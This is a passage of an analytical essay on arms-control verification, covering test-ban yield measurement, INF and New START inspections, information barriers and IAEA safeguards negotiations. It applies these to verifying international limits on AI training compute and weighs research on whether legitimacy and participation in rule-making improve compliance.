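The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States did not ratify it until 1990, and for much of the 1980s accused the Soviet Union of probably breaking it. The accusation rested on seismic estimates. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains that hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves, so a formula based on Nevada tests overestimates the size of explosions elsewhere. It put an 80-kiloton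 American test in Alaska at 300 kilotons. After a correction for geology, the few Soviet tests that still appeared to exceed the limit were within the expected margin of error.

The Reagan administration wanted to measure the size of nuclear explosions on site with a system called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb, and the shock wave crushes it as it spreads. The rate at which the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. Instruments this close can also reveal something about the weapon's design, according to Wade, a senior American nuclear official who took part in the negotiations (*Interview with Troy Ernest Wade II, June 16, 2004*, 2007). A 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions had already led to a safeguard against this. The visitors would bring two complete sets of equipment, and the hosts could take both apart and choose which one the visitors used.

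In 1988 the two countries tried on-site measurement in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan in September. CORRTEX required a perfectly straight hole 30 metres from the one that held the bomb. Soviet drillers could not make a hole that straight, so the Americans offered to drill it themselves. Wade expected Moscow to refuse, but it let American military aircraft fly in a drilling rig and crew.

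The visitors learned the size of the explosion but not the design of the bomb. The White House called the method effective and non-intrusive in a 1988 statement (Reagan Library). But the on-site measurement added surprisingly little information. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom calculated 113 kilotons for the Soviet test from seismic records alone, very close to the on-site result. Their uncertainty factor of 1.28 gives a likely range of about 88 to 145 kilotons, with the top of the range just under the limit.

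The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* says that the trust the scientists built made ratification possible. Van der Vink and Paine argue instead that opponents of a wider test ban had exaggerated the uncertainty for years, and that the real obstacle was the wish of several administrations to go on testing. If they are right, how much detection A "needs" in the model is partly a political choice.

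### Missile factories and covered warheads

Satellites could not reliably follow the mobile missiles that the INF Treaty banned, so the United States first proposed inspecting any missile-related site at any time. Officials then considered what Soviet inspectors could see in America under the same rule, including stealth technology, and the CIA recommended no inspections at all.

The hardest case was a Soviet factory that made a permitted missile, the SS-25, which had the same first stage as the banned SS-20. Opening every container would have exposed the SS-25's design. Coe and Vaynman describe how American engineers solved this problem with an X-ray scanner at the factory gate, which measured the second stage, where the two missiles differed in size. The Soviets remained wary and later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

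Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the danger of exposing weakness. Khrushchev had treated it as a military danger, but Gorbachev's government decided it was mainly an embarrassment for the generals. When Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, warned in August 1986 that inspectors in Europe would find Soviet divisions disorganised and "see all that shame", the political leaders overruled him.

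Coe and Vaynman argue that this reassessment helped cause the treaty. The reassessment might also have resulted from wanting a treaty, since leaders who have decided to make a deal have reason to play down its risks. Vaynman gives politics a larger role in her later book, *Enemies in Agreement*. As the New Books Network describes it, the book uses uncertainty about domestic change, such as a new leader, to explain both why agreements exist and how intrusive they are.

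Under START, signed in 1991, and New START, in force from 2011, inspectors could pick a missile and have the host open its nose. The host first covered the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. New START allowed 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight elsewhere. If one missile in ten had carried extra warheads, checking one random missile on each of ten visits would have had about a 65% chance of finding at least one. If only one in a hundred had, the chance would have been about 10%. That lower chance was tolerable by the standard of effective verification in a treaty that allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads.

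The pandemic halted the two countries' inspections of each other's bases in March 2020, and they had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency arrangements in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. President Putin complained that the West was asking to inspect Russian bomber bases while helping Ukraine attack them. He may have had other motives, but the model predicts less openness in this situation, because information about a base is worth more to a rival that is helping to attack it.

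### A yes or no without the data

Covering warheads is a simple form of *managed access*, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the rule being checked. A host may also shroud machinery or switch off computer screens, as long as inspectors can still verify compliance. Commercial secrets can also need protection. West Germany and Japan worried about industrial espionage when they negotiated inspections of their own facilities.

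An *information barrier* builds the limits into the instrument. A detector measures a closed container, and a small computer compares the reading with a standard that both sides have agreed on. The inspectors see only a green or red light, and the computer erases the reading. The INF scanner was a partial information barrier, because it restricted what inspectors could measure but still showed them an image. American, Russian and IAEA experts developed full information barriers for plutonium from weapons between 1996 and 2002, but their governments never put them into regular use.

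The host and the inspectors have different reasons to distrust a box that measures an item but shows only whether it passed. The host fears that the box secretly stores the reading, while the inspectors fear that someone has rigged it to show a pass. They can check for both by building several identical boxes, using one chosen at random and taking others apart afterwards. Even a box that works as intended can reveal too much if inspectors may keep changing the threshold. They could ask whether a container holds more than a certain amount of plutonium, adjust the amount each time, and narrow the answer to one of 1,024 ranges in ten steps. The parties therefore have to fix the threshold before the inspection and limit how often inspectors can test against it.

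Coe and Vaynman suggest another solution, a third party that sees everything and reports only whether the state complied. It works if both sides believe the third party is impartial and has no spies from the other side. After the experience in Iraq, a government under inspection could reasonably doubt this.

### Proving how chips were used

Under an AI treaty, an information barrier could report whether any job on a group of chips exceeded the permitted number of operations, without the operator revealing the model's weights or training methods. A yes or no is useful only if both sides already agree on what counts as a yes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no equivalent of the objective physical measurements behind nuclear monitoring. An information barrier is therefore much better suited to a limit on computation than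 to a ban on dangerous models.

Without a barrier, Daley writes, a monitor with data on chips, networks and workloads could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which facilities do national-security work and how a laboratory organises training. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares technologies on two measures. A technology whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart needs closer inspection, and one deeply integrated into the rest of the economy exposes more during an inspection. Missile silos do well on both measures, while biotechnology does badly, since the same vessel can brew beer or grow a biological weapon. Daley places large AI clusters in between, because they are big and visible but do many kinds of work.

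*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses the same reasoning to conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. It argues that limits on superintelligence have better prospects, because the balance between transparency and security does not have to be ideal there. The model supports this if both sides dread the race. In the example above, if conflict left each side with 40 points instead of 45, A would need to detect only about 19% of attempts instead of 50%. But if conflict still left each with 45 and B expected 95 points from winning instead of 85, A would need to detect 75%. Superintelligence could make both changes at once, so the result depends on whether governments fear it more than they want it.

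One difficulty specific to computation is deciding how often to report its use. Daily totals of a data centre's computing use would let a rival see when a laboratory starts and finishes each training run. Quarterly totals would hide the schedule but come too late to stop a forbidden run, which a large cluster can finish within a month. A device inside the data centre could instead keep a running total and send an alarm only when a job passed the limit. An honest operator would then reveal almost nothing, but both sides would have to trust the device.

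Some designers would collect much more. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes capturing evidence that identifies every piece of AI work a system does. Monitors could then, in principle, check any rule, and the verification system would not need rebuilding when the rules changed. But it would also create a complete record of the laboratory's activity, so a failure of its privacy protections would harm the host far more than a leaked total would.

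### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that solving one verification problem for AI can worsen another. A monitor can use AI to find forbidden training runs, but it can also use AI to extract secrets from the compliance data, including old data analysed later with better tools. The inspected state therefore provides less data. Domestic opponents of the agreement then point to the remaining uncertainty and demand stricter checks, which require more access and revive the fear of espionage.

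The worked example shows that better analysis can rule out a deal. In the middle row of the table, a deal with inspectors is possible. If better analysis doubles the military value of what inspectors learn, the result is the last row, where no deal is possible, even though the inspectors see nothing new. However, if the same tools also raised detection without inspectors from 30% to 40%, a deal would again be just possible, at 60% detection. Better analysis therefore helps or hurts depending on whether it improves outside observation faster than it exposes secrets through inspections.

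The nuclear record contains both results. In SALT I, better satellites made agreement easier. The test-ban debates look more like Daley's loop. Critics argued that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Daley notes that the effect was real, but that its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions, and opponents chose the most alarming ones. Later, when seismic estimates were good, the United States still insisted on using CORRTEX for every Soviet test above 50 kilotons, a third of the legal limit, according to a document published by the Federation of American Scientists. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, fear of espionage led engineers to build a narrower instrument that satisfied both governments.

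The loop is therefore a real danger but not inevitable, and political will seems to have mattered at least as much as instruments. Daley, who assumes that both sides want a deal, hopes only to slow the loop. He wants a technical body to measure how much information each monitoring method leaks, especially when monitors combine many answers with data from elsewhere. He also wants the inspected state to be able to audit what monitors collected and kept. He calls this property *filterability*, and concedes that nobody knows whether it can be achieved for frontier AI against a hostile state.

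Daley also recommends that rivals test methods together before their negotiating positions harden. He cites the international group of scientists who spent two decades developing ideas that diplomats later used to monitor the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, though he admits that this pace is far too slow for AI. The Joint Verification Experiment was much faster. The two governments signed the agreement to conduct it at the end of May 1988 and completed both measurements by mid-September, although their engineers had been working on the equipment and procedures since the 1976 treaty.

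## What legitimacy means and whether it makes states comply

A government may refuse to admit inspectors because it thinks its rivals wrote the rules for their own benefit, even if the inspectors' instruments would keep its secrets safe. Many states without nuclear weapons openly criticised the NPT as unfair and discriminatory, according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*, and Argentina described it as "the disarmament of the disarmed". Argentina stayed out until 1995, but most countries joined much sooner, including many that shared the complaint, so a treaty can attract members who think it unfair. Scholars disagree about whether such members comply less.

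### The right to rule and the belief in it

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes *normative* legitimacy, the right to make rules and penalise violations, from *sociological* legitimacy, the widespread belief that an institution has that right. Arguments about whether the World Trade Organization (WTO) is legitimate are usually about the right itself. An inspectorate that secretly worked for one member would have only sociological legitimacy, and would lose it if the secret came out. Sociological legitimacy matters more for predicting whether a government will open its data centres to inspectors, because governments act on what they believe.

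Legitimacy concerns reasons for complying with a rule that do not depend on liking it. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of a club whose members have agreed to follow its rules, and so have a reason to follow even one they think useless. A state that accepts inspection needs a reason of this kind because it cannot know in advance which visits will be inconvenient.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf asked what could justify the European Union's authority. He distinguished *input legitimacy*, which comes from people's participation in making decisions, from *output legitimacy*, which comes from solving their problems. A country's seat on the IAEA's Board contributes to the agency's input legitimacy, and the agency's ability to warn that country of a neighbour's bomb programme contributes to its output legitimacy. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy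 for international organisations*, point out that researchers often equate input with democracy and output with effectiveness, though a procedure can also be efficient and an outcome can also be democratic.

### Legality, consent, popularity and effectiveness

Legality is not enough for legitimacy. Governments elected the members of the UN Commission on Human Rights under its proper procedures, but some of those members were notorious abusers of human rights, and Libya chaired it in 2003. The Commission had lost most of its authority by 2005, when the UN Secretary-General called for its replacement.

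Consent can mean little if refusing would do a state too much harm. A small democracy that stayed out of the WTO would struggle to take part in world trade, so Buchanan and Keohane doubt that such a country's membership is voluntary enough to make the WTO legitimate. The same doubt applies to a country that accepts inspectors to avoid losing aid.

Popularity is a poor test of an institution's legitimacy because the people it restrains may dislike it for restraining them. If a democracy were fighting an unjust war, its voters might oppose an international body set up to stop such wars, but Buchanan and Keohane argue that this would hardly make the body illegitimate. Effectiveness is not enough for legitimacy either. In their example, an organisation that succeeds in freeing trade but abuses human rights does not gain the right to rule from its success.

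They also separate legitimacy from justice. People disagree too much about what justice requires, and progress towards justice needs working institutions, so anyone who supported only fully just institutions would have almost none to support.

### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane's test of legitimacy has three parts. First, an institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights. Second, it should avoid persistent serious injustice, provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better, and live up to its own procedures and goals. Third, it should give outsiders enough information to judge all this and to challenge whom it answers to and what it is for. Buchanan and Keohane treat the second part's conditions as strong presumptions, so an institution that protects basic rights might pass despite failing one of them if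 the alternatives were worse.

The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme is an example of an institution failing to live up to its own procedures. The programme let Iraq sell $64.2 billion of oil under sanctions to pay for food and other humanitarian goods. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's circle, and UN bodies did not follow their own rules for holding people to account.

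The last part of the test, which concerns openness, is based on a comparison with used cars. If a seller won't let a buyer take the car to a mechanic, the buyer can reasonably assume that something is wrong with it. Similarly, outsiders who can't tell whether an institution works can still tell whether it hides the evidence. An inspectorate has trouble meeting this requirement, because states admit it partly on the condition that it keeps what it learns confidential. But Buchanan and Keohane accept that openness can do harm and require only a strong presumption in its favour. An inspectorate could publish its methods, budget and overall conclusions while keeping the measurements secret, though critics would have to take some of its findings on trust.

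By this standard, the NPT's weakest point is the nuclear-weapon states' promise of disarmament talks. Scheinman (2021) describes rigid camps, some of which see slow disarmament as bad faith while others attribute it to relations between the major powers. The camps also disagree about whether progress on arms control treaties would make other states more willing to tighten non-proliferation rules.

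Buchanan and Keohane reject the idea that an institution's right to rule depends on every state's consent, since that would give tyrannies a veto. In AI governance, however, China could refuse inspections in its own data centres whatever anyone thought of its government. An American-Chinese inspectorate would therefore need Beijing's cooperation to function. Even with that cooperation, it could still fail Buchanan and Keohane's standard if democracies affected by its decisions had no part in them.

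### Why a say in the rules might help

In *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990), the international lawyer Thomas Franck tried to explain why powerful states obey rules that nobody can force on them. He argued that a rule pulls states towards compliance when they believe it came about by the right process. The pull is stronger if the rule is clear, carries recognised marks of authority, treats like cases alike, and fits into a wider system of rules about how rules are made. A limit of 10^26 operations, for example, is clearer than a ban on dangerous models. Buchanan and Keohane object that Franck does not separate clearly enough what is legitimate from what states believe to be legitimate, though only the belief is needed to predict compliance.

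Governments could feel more obliged to follow rules they had a say in. A government that helped write a rule through a procedure it accepted will find it awkward to argue later that the rule does not bind it.

Participation could also improve the rules. The people who run a reactor or a data centre know which records already exist and which measurements would interrupt the work. States with nuclear industries helped draft the safeguards that now apply to them. But people with that knowledge can also leave gaps in the rules that only they know about.

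Officials and companies that took part in the negotiations may defend the result against domestic critics. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, lists domestic politics as one of two main reasons optimists give for the treaty's success. The other is that the treaty reduces uncertainty about what other states are doing and so gives states more to lose by cheating. Public hostility can instead weaken support, as when protesters against the WTO disrupted its meetings and made it politically harder for governments to back its policies.

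A state that can change the rules from inside also has less reason to leave when its circumstances change. Buchanan and Keohane expect support based on moral reasons to last longer than support based on self-interest or fear, because interests shift and threats lose credibility. CSIS notes that only North Korea has withdrawn from the NPT. This is weak evidence of loyalty, since a government that does not want a bomb gives up little by staying in.

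Only the sense of obligation requires anyone to believe that the rules are legitimate. A state may simply use its part in the negotiations to get better terms. In the numerical example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, state B needed a deal worth at least 51 points to keep admitting inspectors. If it negotiated a deal worth 55, it would have more reason to comply, even if it thought the arrangement illegitimate. Premise 4, which holds that parties grant access more readily when they helped to make the rules, could therefore be true for reasons unrelated to legitimacy.

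### Do treaties ask for much?

In the early 1990s, the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that states generally keep their treaties with hardly any punishment. They thought breaches usually came from ambiguous wording, lack of capacity, or social and economic changes, and seldom from deliberate cheating. They recommended consultation, technical and financial help, and openness. If they are right, well-drafted rules that the parties regard as their own should need little enforcement.

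Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75% has done any harm. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds few in either, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that her orchestras switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose what to commit to, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore ask how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it, which they call the *depth* of cooperation.

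Deeper treaties create greater temptations. In a simplified version of their reasoning, let G be what a state gains by cheating for one period, and L what it loses in each later period if the other side retaliates by ending cooperation for n periods. If a benefit next period is worth δ times the same benefit now, cheating does not pay as long as

G ≤ L × δ(1 − δⁿ) / (1 − δ)

Downs and colleagues use δ = 0.95. At that value, two periods of retaliation deter cheating only if G is less than about 1.9 times L, while permanent retaliation deters it if G is less than 19 times L. In their own model of two countries with 100% tariffs, two periods of retaliation can protect a 5% tariff cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%.

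The calculation assumes that the other side detects cheating immediately. If a state could cheat for three periods before being caught, permanent retaliation would deter it only up to about 6 times L. Slow detection therefore limits how much a treaty can require, whatever the parties think of its legitimacy.

The arms control record partly supports Downs and colleagues. The second SALT agreement let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%, which closely matched what both sides had planned anyway. START was deeper, cutting warheads by about 40%, but they suspect it looks deeper than it was because it is measured against a Soviet system that no longer existed. This explanation works less well for the INF Treaty, which the Soviet Union signed four years before collapsing. That treaty required a real sacrifice and had no outside enforcer, though each side could have abandoned it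 if the other cheated.

The example of oil tankers bears more directly on inspection. From 1954, international rules limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but for more than two decades discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments began requiring separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Port officials could check for the tanks and could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Because the new rule combined a visible requirement with a serious penalty, we can't tell from this case which of them mattered more.

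A binding limit on frontier AI would be deep, because each side would give up something it badly wants. High compliance with undemanding treaties is therefore weak evidence that a sense of ownership would keep an AI agreement going. The critique addresses whether deep treaties need enforcement. It does not show that participation is useless, because such treaties could need both participation and enforcement.

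### Treaties that select the willing

A treaty may also have a good record because only states that were going to comply anyway joined it. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, illustrates the problem with a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. Only the sick take it, so comparing them afterwards with the healthy patients who didn't shows little about whether the drug works.

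Von Stein tested this on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, whose signatories promise not to restrict payments abroad for current transactions such as imports. Her data covered up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. An earlier study by Beth Simmons had found that signing reduced the probability of restrictions by up to 27 percentage points. But von Stein found that the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed. The IMF encouraged countries to sign once they had removed most of their restrictions.

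Von Stein then used a statistical model that allows for unmeasured causes of both signing and complying, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy. Selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the effect that the standard method attributed to the treaty. In a country's first year without restrictions, signing still reduced the probability of new restrictions by 13 percentage points. By the second year, the effect had almost disappeared, compared with 23 points under the standard method.

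Simmons and Hopkins, in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), answered that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time, so evidence of screening does not rule out a real effect. They also criticised von Stein's model for its strong statistical assumptions. The general warning still holds, but her figures should not be applied to weapons treaties, because payment restrictions are easy to see and a government that reimposes them does not threaten another's survival.

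Screening can itself be useful to a verifier, because the decision to join is informative if joining burdens a cheat much more than an honest state. Kaplow (2015) argues that several institutions that merely screen can together reveal what a state wants, and that this information affects how others behave. Syria never accepted the Additional Protocol, but neither have many countries that are under no suspicion, so refusal is an unreliable sign of a state's intentions. Screening would also be of little help in a treaty between the United States and China, because there would be no agreement if either stayed out, even if its refusal clearly revealed its intentions.

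### American pressure and membership of the NPT

Rebecca Davis Gibbons attributes support for the NPT mainly to decades of effort by the US government. In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, she argues that the United States could use ordinary diplomacy to win over countries closely tied to it. Winning over countries with weaker ties took rewards, attention from senior leaders, or coordinated pressure from the United States and its allies. Hostile countries might face threats of aid cuts or even force. From case studies of Japan, Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba, she concludes that American influence drove their decisions on joining, not security, fairness or economic considerations.

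The dates fit her account. Japan ratified in 1976, Indonesia in 1979 and Egypt in 1981, while Cuba, by far the most hostile of the four to Washington, joined only in 2002. Four cases are too few to rule out other explanations. Egypt, for example, had also just made peace with Israel. But the case studies examine how governments reached their decisions, which a comparison of members with non-members cannot do.

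If Gibbons is right, states joined despite complaints about fairness because US leverage outweighed those complaints. But a government that signed under pressure can still delay inspectors or interpret its duties narrowly, and her argument about membership leaves open whether pressured members do this more often. Such leverage would also be hard to use on a rival of similar strength. The United States could withhold aid from Egypt, but it has no comparable leverage over China.

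### Statistical studies of the NPT

India, Israel and Pakistan, which stayed out of the NPT, all have nuclear weapons. According to CSIS, no country has produced them while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. We would expect this contrast even if the treaty did nothing. Suppose 90 countries have little interest in a bomb and each has a 1% chance of seeking one, while 10 are interested and each has a 50% chance. If the 90 join and the 10 stay out, non-members will be fifty times as likely as members to seek a bomb, even though membership changed no country's behaviour.

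Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to remove this bias in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used governments' records on other treaties to estimate how willing each was to join treaties in general, and adjusted for this when comparing NPT members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence of a treaty effect than an unadjusted comparison, but a government's general willingness to join treaties may not reflect how much it wants a bomb.

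CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that thirteen quantitative studies of this effect reached varied results, and examines whether statistics can identify it at all. Few countries have ever sought nuclear weapons, and almost every country now belongs to the treaty, so a handful of cases can change a study's result.

Even a perfect estimate of the NPT's effect would not show whether having a say in the rules matters. These studies measure whether a state sought weapons, but a state can forgo weapons and still keep inspectors out of sensitive places. Members without nuclear weapons also accepted the same treaty text, whether or not they had influenced it. Comparing members with non-members therefore combines the effects of inspection, threats, security guarantees and any sense of obligation.

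### Experiments on public confidence

Dellmuth and colleagues avoided the selection problem by deciding at random who received which information. In autumn 2016 they surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. The survey covered the IMF and the UN's work on security and climate change. Some people read a short hypothetical description of an organisation, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10.

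Each of the six qualities they tested raised average confidence:

| Quality described | Rise in confidence, in points |
|---|---|
| Strengthens democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| Makes decisions efficiently | 0.46 |
| Makes decisions openly | 0.43 |
| Distributes benefits equally | 0.38 |
| Solves problems effectively | 0.37 |
| Gives members an equal say | 0.26 |

Both procedure and performance affected public confidence, so neither input nor output legitimacy explains it on its own. The increases are small on an eleven-point scale, but each came from a single short prompt, and Dellmuth and colleagues think continuous exposure would have a larger effect.

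An equal say, the quality closest to premise 4, had the smallest effect and was not statistically significant for any of the three organisations individually. For security, only openness and the promotion of democracy had significant effects. But Dellmuth and colleagues cite research by Tana Johnson, who found that organisations lose perceived legitimacy when they give major states such as the United States and Russia special power over decisions.

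The experiment measured what citizens thought after reading a sentence, and their answers did not require them to give anything up. A government deciding whether to admit inspectors has military secrets to protect and a rival to fear, and its officials know far more about the organisation than most respondents did. Public confidence might make it easier for that government to agree to inspections, but the experiment did not measure compliance.

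Better evidence would come from comparing governments that have similar secrets but different degrees of influence over the rules. Researchers could compare how soon the Additional Protocol was accepted by countries that had seats on the IAEA's Board when it approved the protocol in 1997 and by countries that did not. But the Board reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, which have more to hide from inspectors and more to gain from being trusted. Any difference between the two groups might therefore come from their nuclear industries rather than their part in approving the protocol.

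## How the states under inspection shaped the nuclear rules

The NPT required parties without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, but left the details to later talks. West Germany, Japan and several other industrial countries would not ratify until they knew what inspectors could do in their plants. The talks that followed bear more directly on premise 4 than a comparison of Board members with other states, because the governments facing inspection bargained over the rules before deciding whether to accept them.

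### Industrial secrets and unequal burdens

In the late 1960s West Germany, Japan and Italy were building up civilian nuclear industries and hoped to export. Inspectors might learn how a factory made its fuel and pass this on to a competitor. Some of the strongest competitors were American and British firms, whose governments did not have to admit inspectors. Ungerer, who represented West Germany in Vienna, wrote in *Safeguards* (1971) that the industrial states feared the treaty would discriminate against them in peaceful technology as well as in weapons, and so hold back their economies.

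The United States and Britain tried to meet this complaint by volunteering for inspection. According to the IAEA's *Ready for negotiation* (1971), the American offer covered all nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance, and the British offer was similar. Ozga (2001) reports in *The Principles of Nuclear Control* that the Soviet Union insisted on staying outside any such system. In the 1980s, however, the Soviet Union, France and China each made a limited offer.

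These *voluntary offers* were meant to share the burden of inspection. They did little for non-proliferation, since the countries making them already had nuclear weapons. Ungerer thought they could dispel the remaining fears of discrimination once inspections began. But the offers established equal treatment more in principle than in practice, because the IAEA inspects only some of the eligible plants. Inspecting an American reactor uses money that could pay for a more informative inspection elsewhere.

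### The dispute over Euratom

Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organisation, had already been inspecting civilian plants in Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany since around 1960. Its members considered its measurements more accurate than the IAEA's. It also protected them from spies, since the IAEA might send an inspector from the Soviet bloc. Euratom's inspections covered France's civilian industry, which the NPT would exempt.

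A 1965 American draft of the treaty would have accepted Euratom's safeguards as equivalent to the IAEA's. The Soviet Union objected that this amounted to self-inspection. The objection was not quite fair, because Euratom's staff came from several countries and its inspections reassured France, which had its own reasons to watch West Germany. But all six Euratom members belonged to NATO and the Soviet Union had no part in the inspections, so they gave Moscow little reassurance.

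The final text of the NPT let groups of states negotiate jointly with the IAEA but did not settle who would inspect what. Euratom had set out its conditions in October 1967. It wanted the IAEA to check Euratom's controls rather than inspect plants directly, and to follow nuclear material rather than supervise facilities. In November 1969, West Germany attached similar conditions to its ratification.

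### The Safeguards Committee

The IAEA's Board set up a committee in April 1970 to work out a model agreement. Nearly 50 countries took part in 82 meetings between June 1970 and March 1971, and they settled every difficult point without a vote. Any IAEA member could attend, whether or not it had signed the NPT. Roehrlich (2018), in *Negotiating Verification*, names Argentina, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa as active participants with little or no intention of signing.

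Fischer writes in *History of the IAEA* that the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and most of Eastern Europe pressed for wide access. Among the countries that wanted limits, West Germany and Japan had the most influence. West Germany had bargaining power because it could refuse to ratify. Roehrlich explains that the committee let it play a leading role because many governments thought it might want a bomb, so its ratification was critical.

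West Germany's main success was the *strategic point*, an idea developed at its nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe. On routine visits, inspectors would go only to preselected places where nuclear material is easiest to measure, contain or observe. At a fuel factory, for example, they might weigh the uranium powder that arrives and count the fuel rods that leave, without watching the machines in between. If one step was commercially sensitive, the state could ask for a separate accounting area around it, so that inspectors measured what went in and came out.

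The Board approved the committee's model in 1971, and it became known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Its text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), contains several other protections for states. The agency may ask for only the minimum information it needs, and must protect commercial secrets. A state can show particularly sensitive designs to inspectors on its own premises instead of sending them to Vienna. It can also reject individual inspectors, although the agency may refer repeated refusals to the Board.

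Fischer, Ozga and Roehrlich describe many other proposals, which had mixed success:

| Proposal | Supporters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep routine visits to strategic points | Euratom countries | Accepted |
| Exempt uranium mining and ore processing | Uranium exporters | Accepted, but states must report ore exports and imports |
| Check that a state runs its accounting system, but not what the system finds | Japan | Rejected; inspectors make their own measurements |
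| Abolish unannounced visits | Japan | Rejected |
| Allow access beyond strategic points only after a state reports abnormal losses | West Germany, South Africa | Rejected |
| Concern inspectors only with material the state has reported | South Africa | Rejected |

The last proposal would have made it impossible to check whether a declaration was complete. Otto Lendvai, the Hungarian delegate, objected that each state could then decide for itself what to declare, and most delegations agreed. South Africa was then starting work on the enrichment plant that later produced the uranium for its bombs. An open committee lets honest operators protect their business, but a government that may want to hide something can use it too.

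### A ceiling on inspections

The committee also capped the time inspectors could spend on routine visits. The model agreement counts this in person-days, with 300 to a person-year. A reactor adds a sixth of a person-year, or 50 person-days, to the country's annual maximum. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the maximum in person-days is

30 × √E

where E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput, whichever is larger. It is measured in *effective kilograms*, which for plutonium are the same as ordinary kilograms. (Such a plant gets at least 1.5 person-years however small it is.)

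A plant that handles 2,000 kg of plutonium a year can therefore receive up to 30 × 44.7, or about 1,340, person-days of inspection. One that handles 8,000 kg, like the stylised reprocessing plant discussed earlier, can receive up to about 2,680. The larger plant has four times the throughput but only twice the maximum inspection time. If measurement errors stay at 1% of throughput, the uncertainty in its accounts is 80 kg, compared with 20 kg at the smaller plant. The square-root rule limited costs and disruption for the countries planning the largest plants, where accounting is weakest.

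The ceilings weakened inspection less than they appear to. Nearly nine person-years is enough to keep an inspector at the larger plant around the clock, and cameras and seals do not count towards the total. Myron Kratzer, an American delegate whose account appeared alongside Ungerer's, thought the system could work within the ceilings if the agency used its people efficiently and developed better instruments.

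### Separate terms for Euratom and Japan

Even this model did not satisfy the Euratom governments, which instructed their negotiators to seek terms under which Euratom would apply the safeguards and the IAEA would only make spot checks. The IAEA refused. After long negotiations, the two organisations agreed that both would inspect, with Euratom's inspectors spending more days at each plant, and that they would coordinate to avoid duplicating work. Japan obtained nearly the same terms, on condition that it built a national inspection system as effective and independent as Euratom's.

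IAEA negotiators said these arrangements were made for purely technical and organisational reasons. Fischer calls this "a convenient fiction", because West Germany and Japan would not have ratified without them. The Euratom agreement was ready for signature in April 1973. The five Euratom countries without nuclear weapons ratified the NPT together in May 1975, and Japan followed in June 1976. The Euratom and Japanese safeguards agreements both took effect in 1977.

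This is some of the best evidence for premise 4. Governments that had held back got rules they could accept and then opened their plants to inspection. But it does not show that taking part itself made them more willing, since they might have ratified just as readily if someone else had offered the same terms. It also complicates Gibbons's conclusion that American influence, rather than fairness, brought Japan into the treaty. The United States worked hard to bring the industrial countries in, partly by accepting limits they wanted. Ozga writes that it backed West Germany's approach over the protests of the IAEA's own staff.

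### What the limits cost

Ozga calls the design's weaknesses "the price to be paid to make the system acceptable". Inspectors who kept to strategic points at Tuwaitha did not see the Iraqi weapons work in nearby buildings. The committee had given little thought to such a case. Italy's representative said he could not imagine the agency having to deal with material a state had failed to declare. American officials told an IAEA official that the agency need not search for secret activities, because the United States would supply information when necessary.

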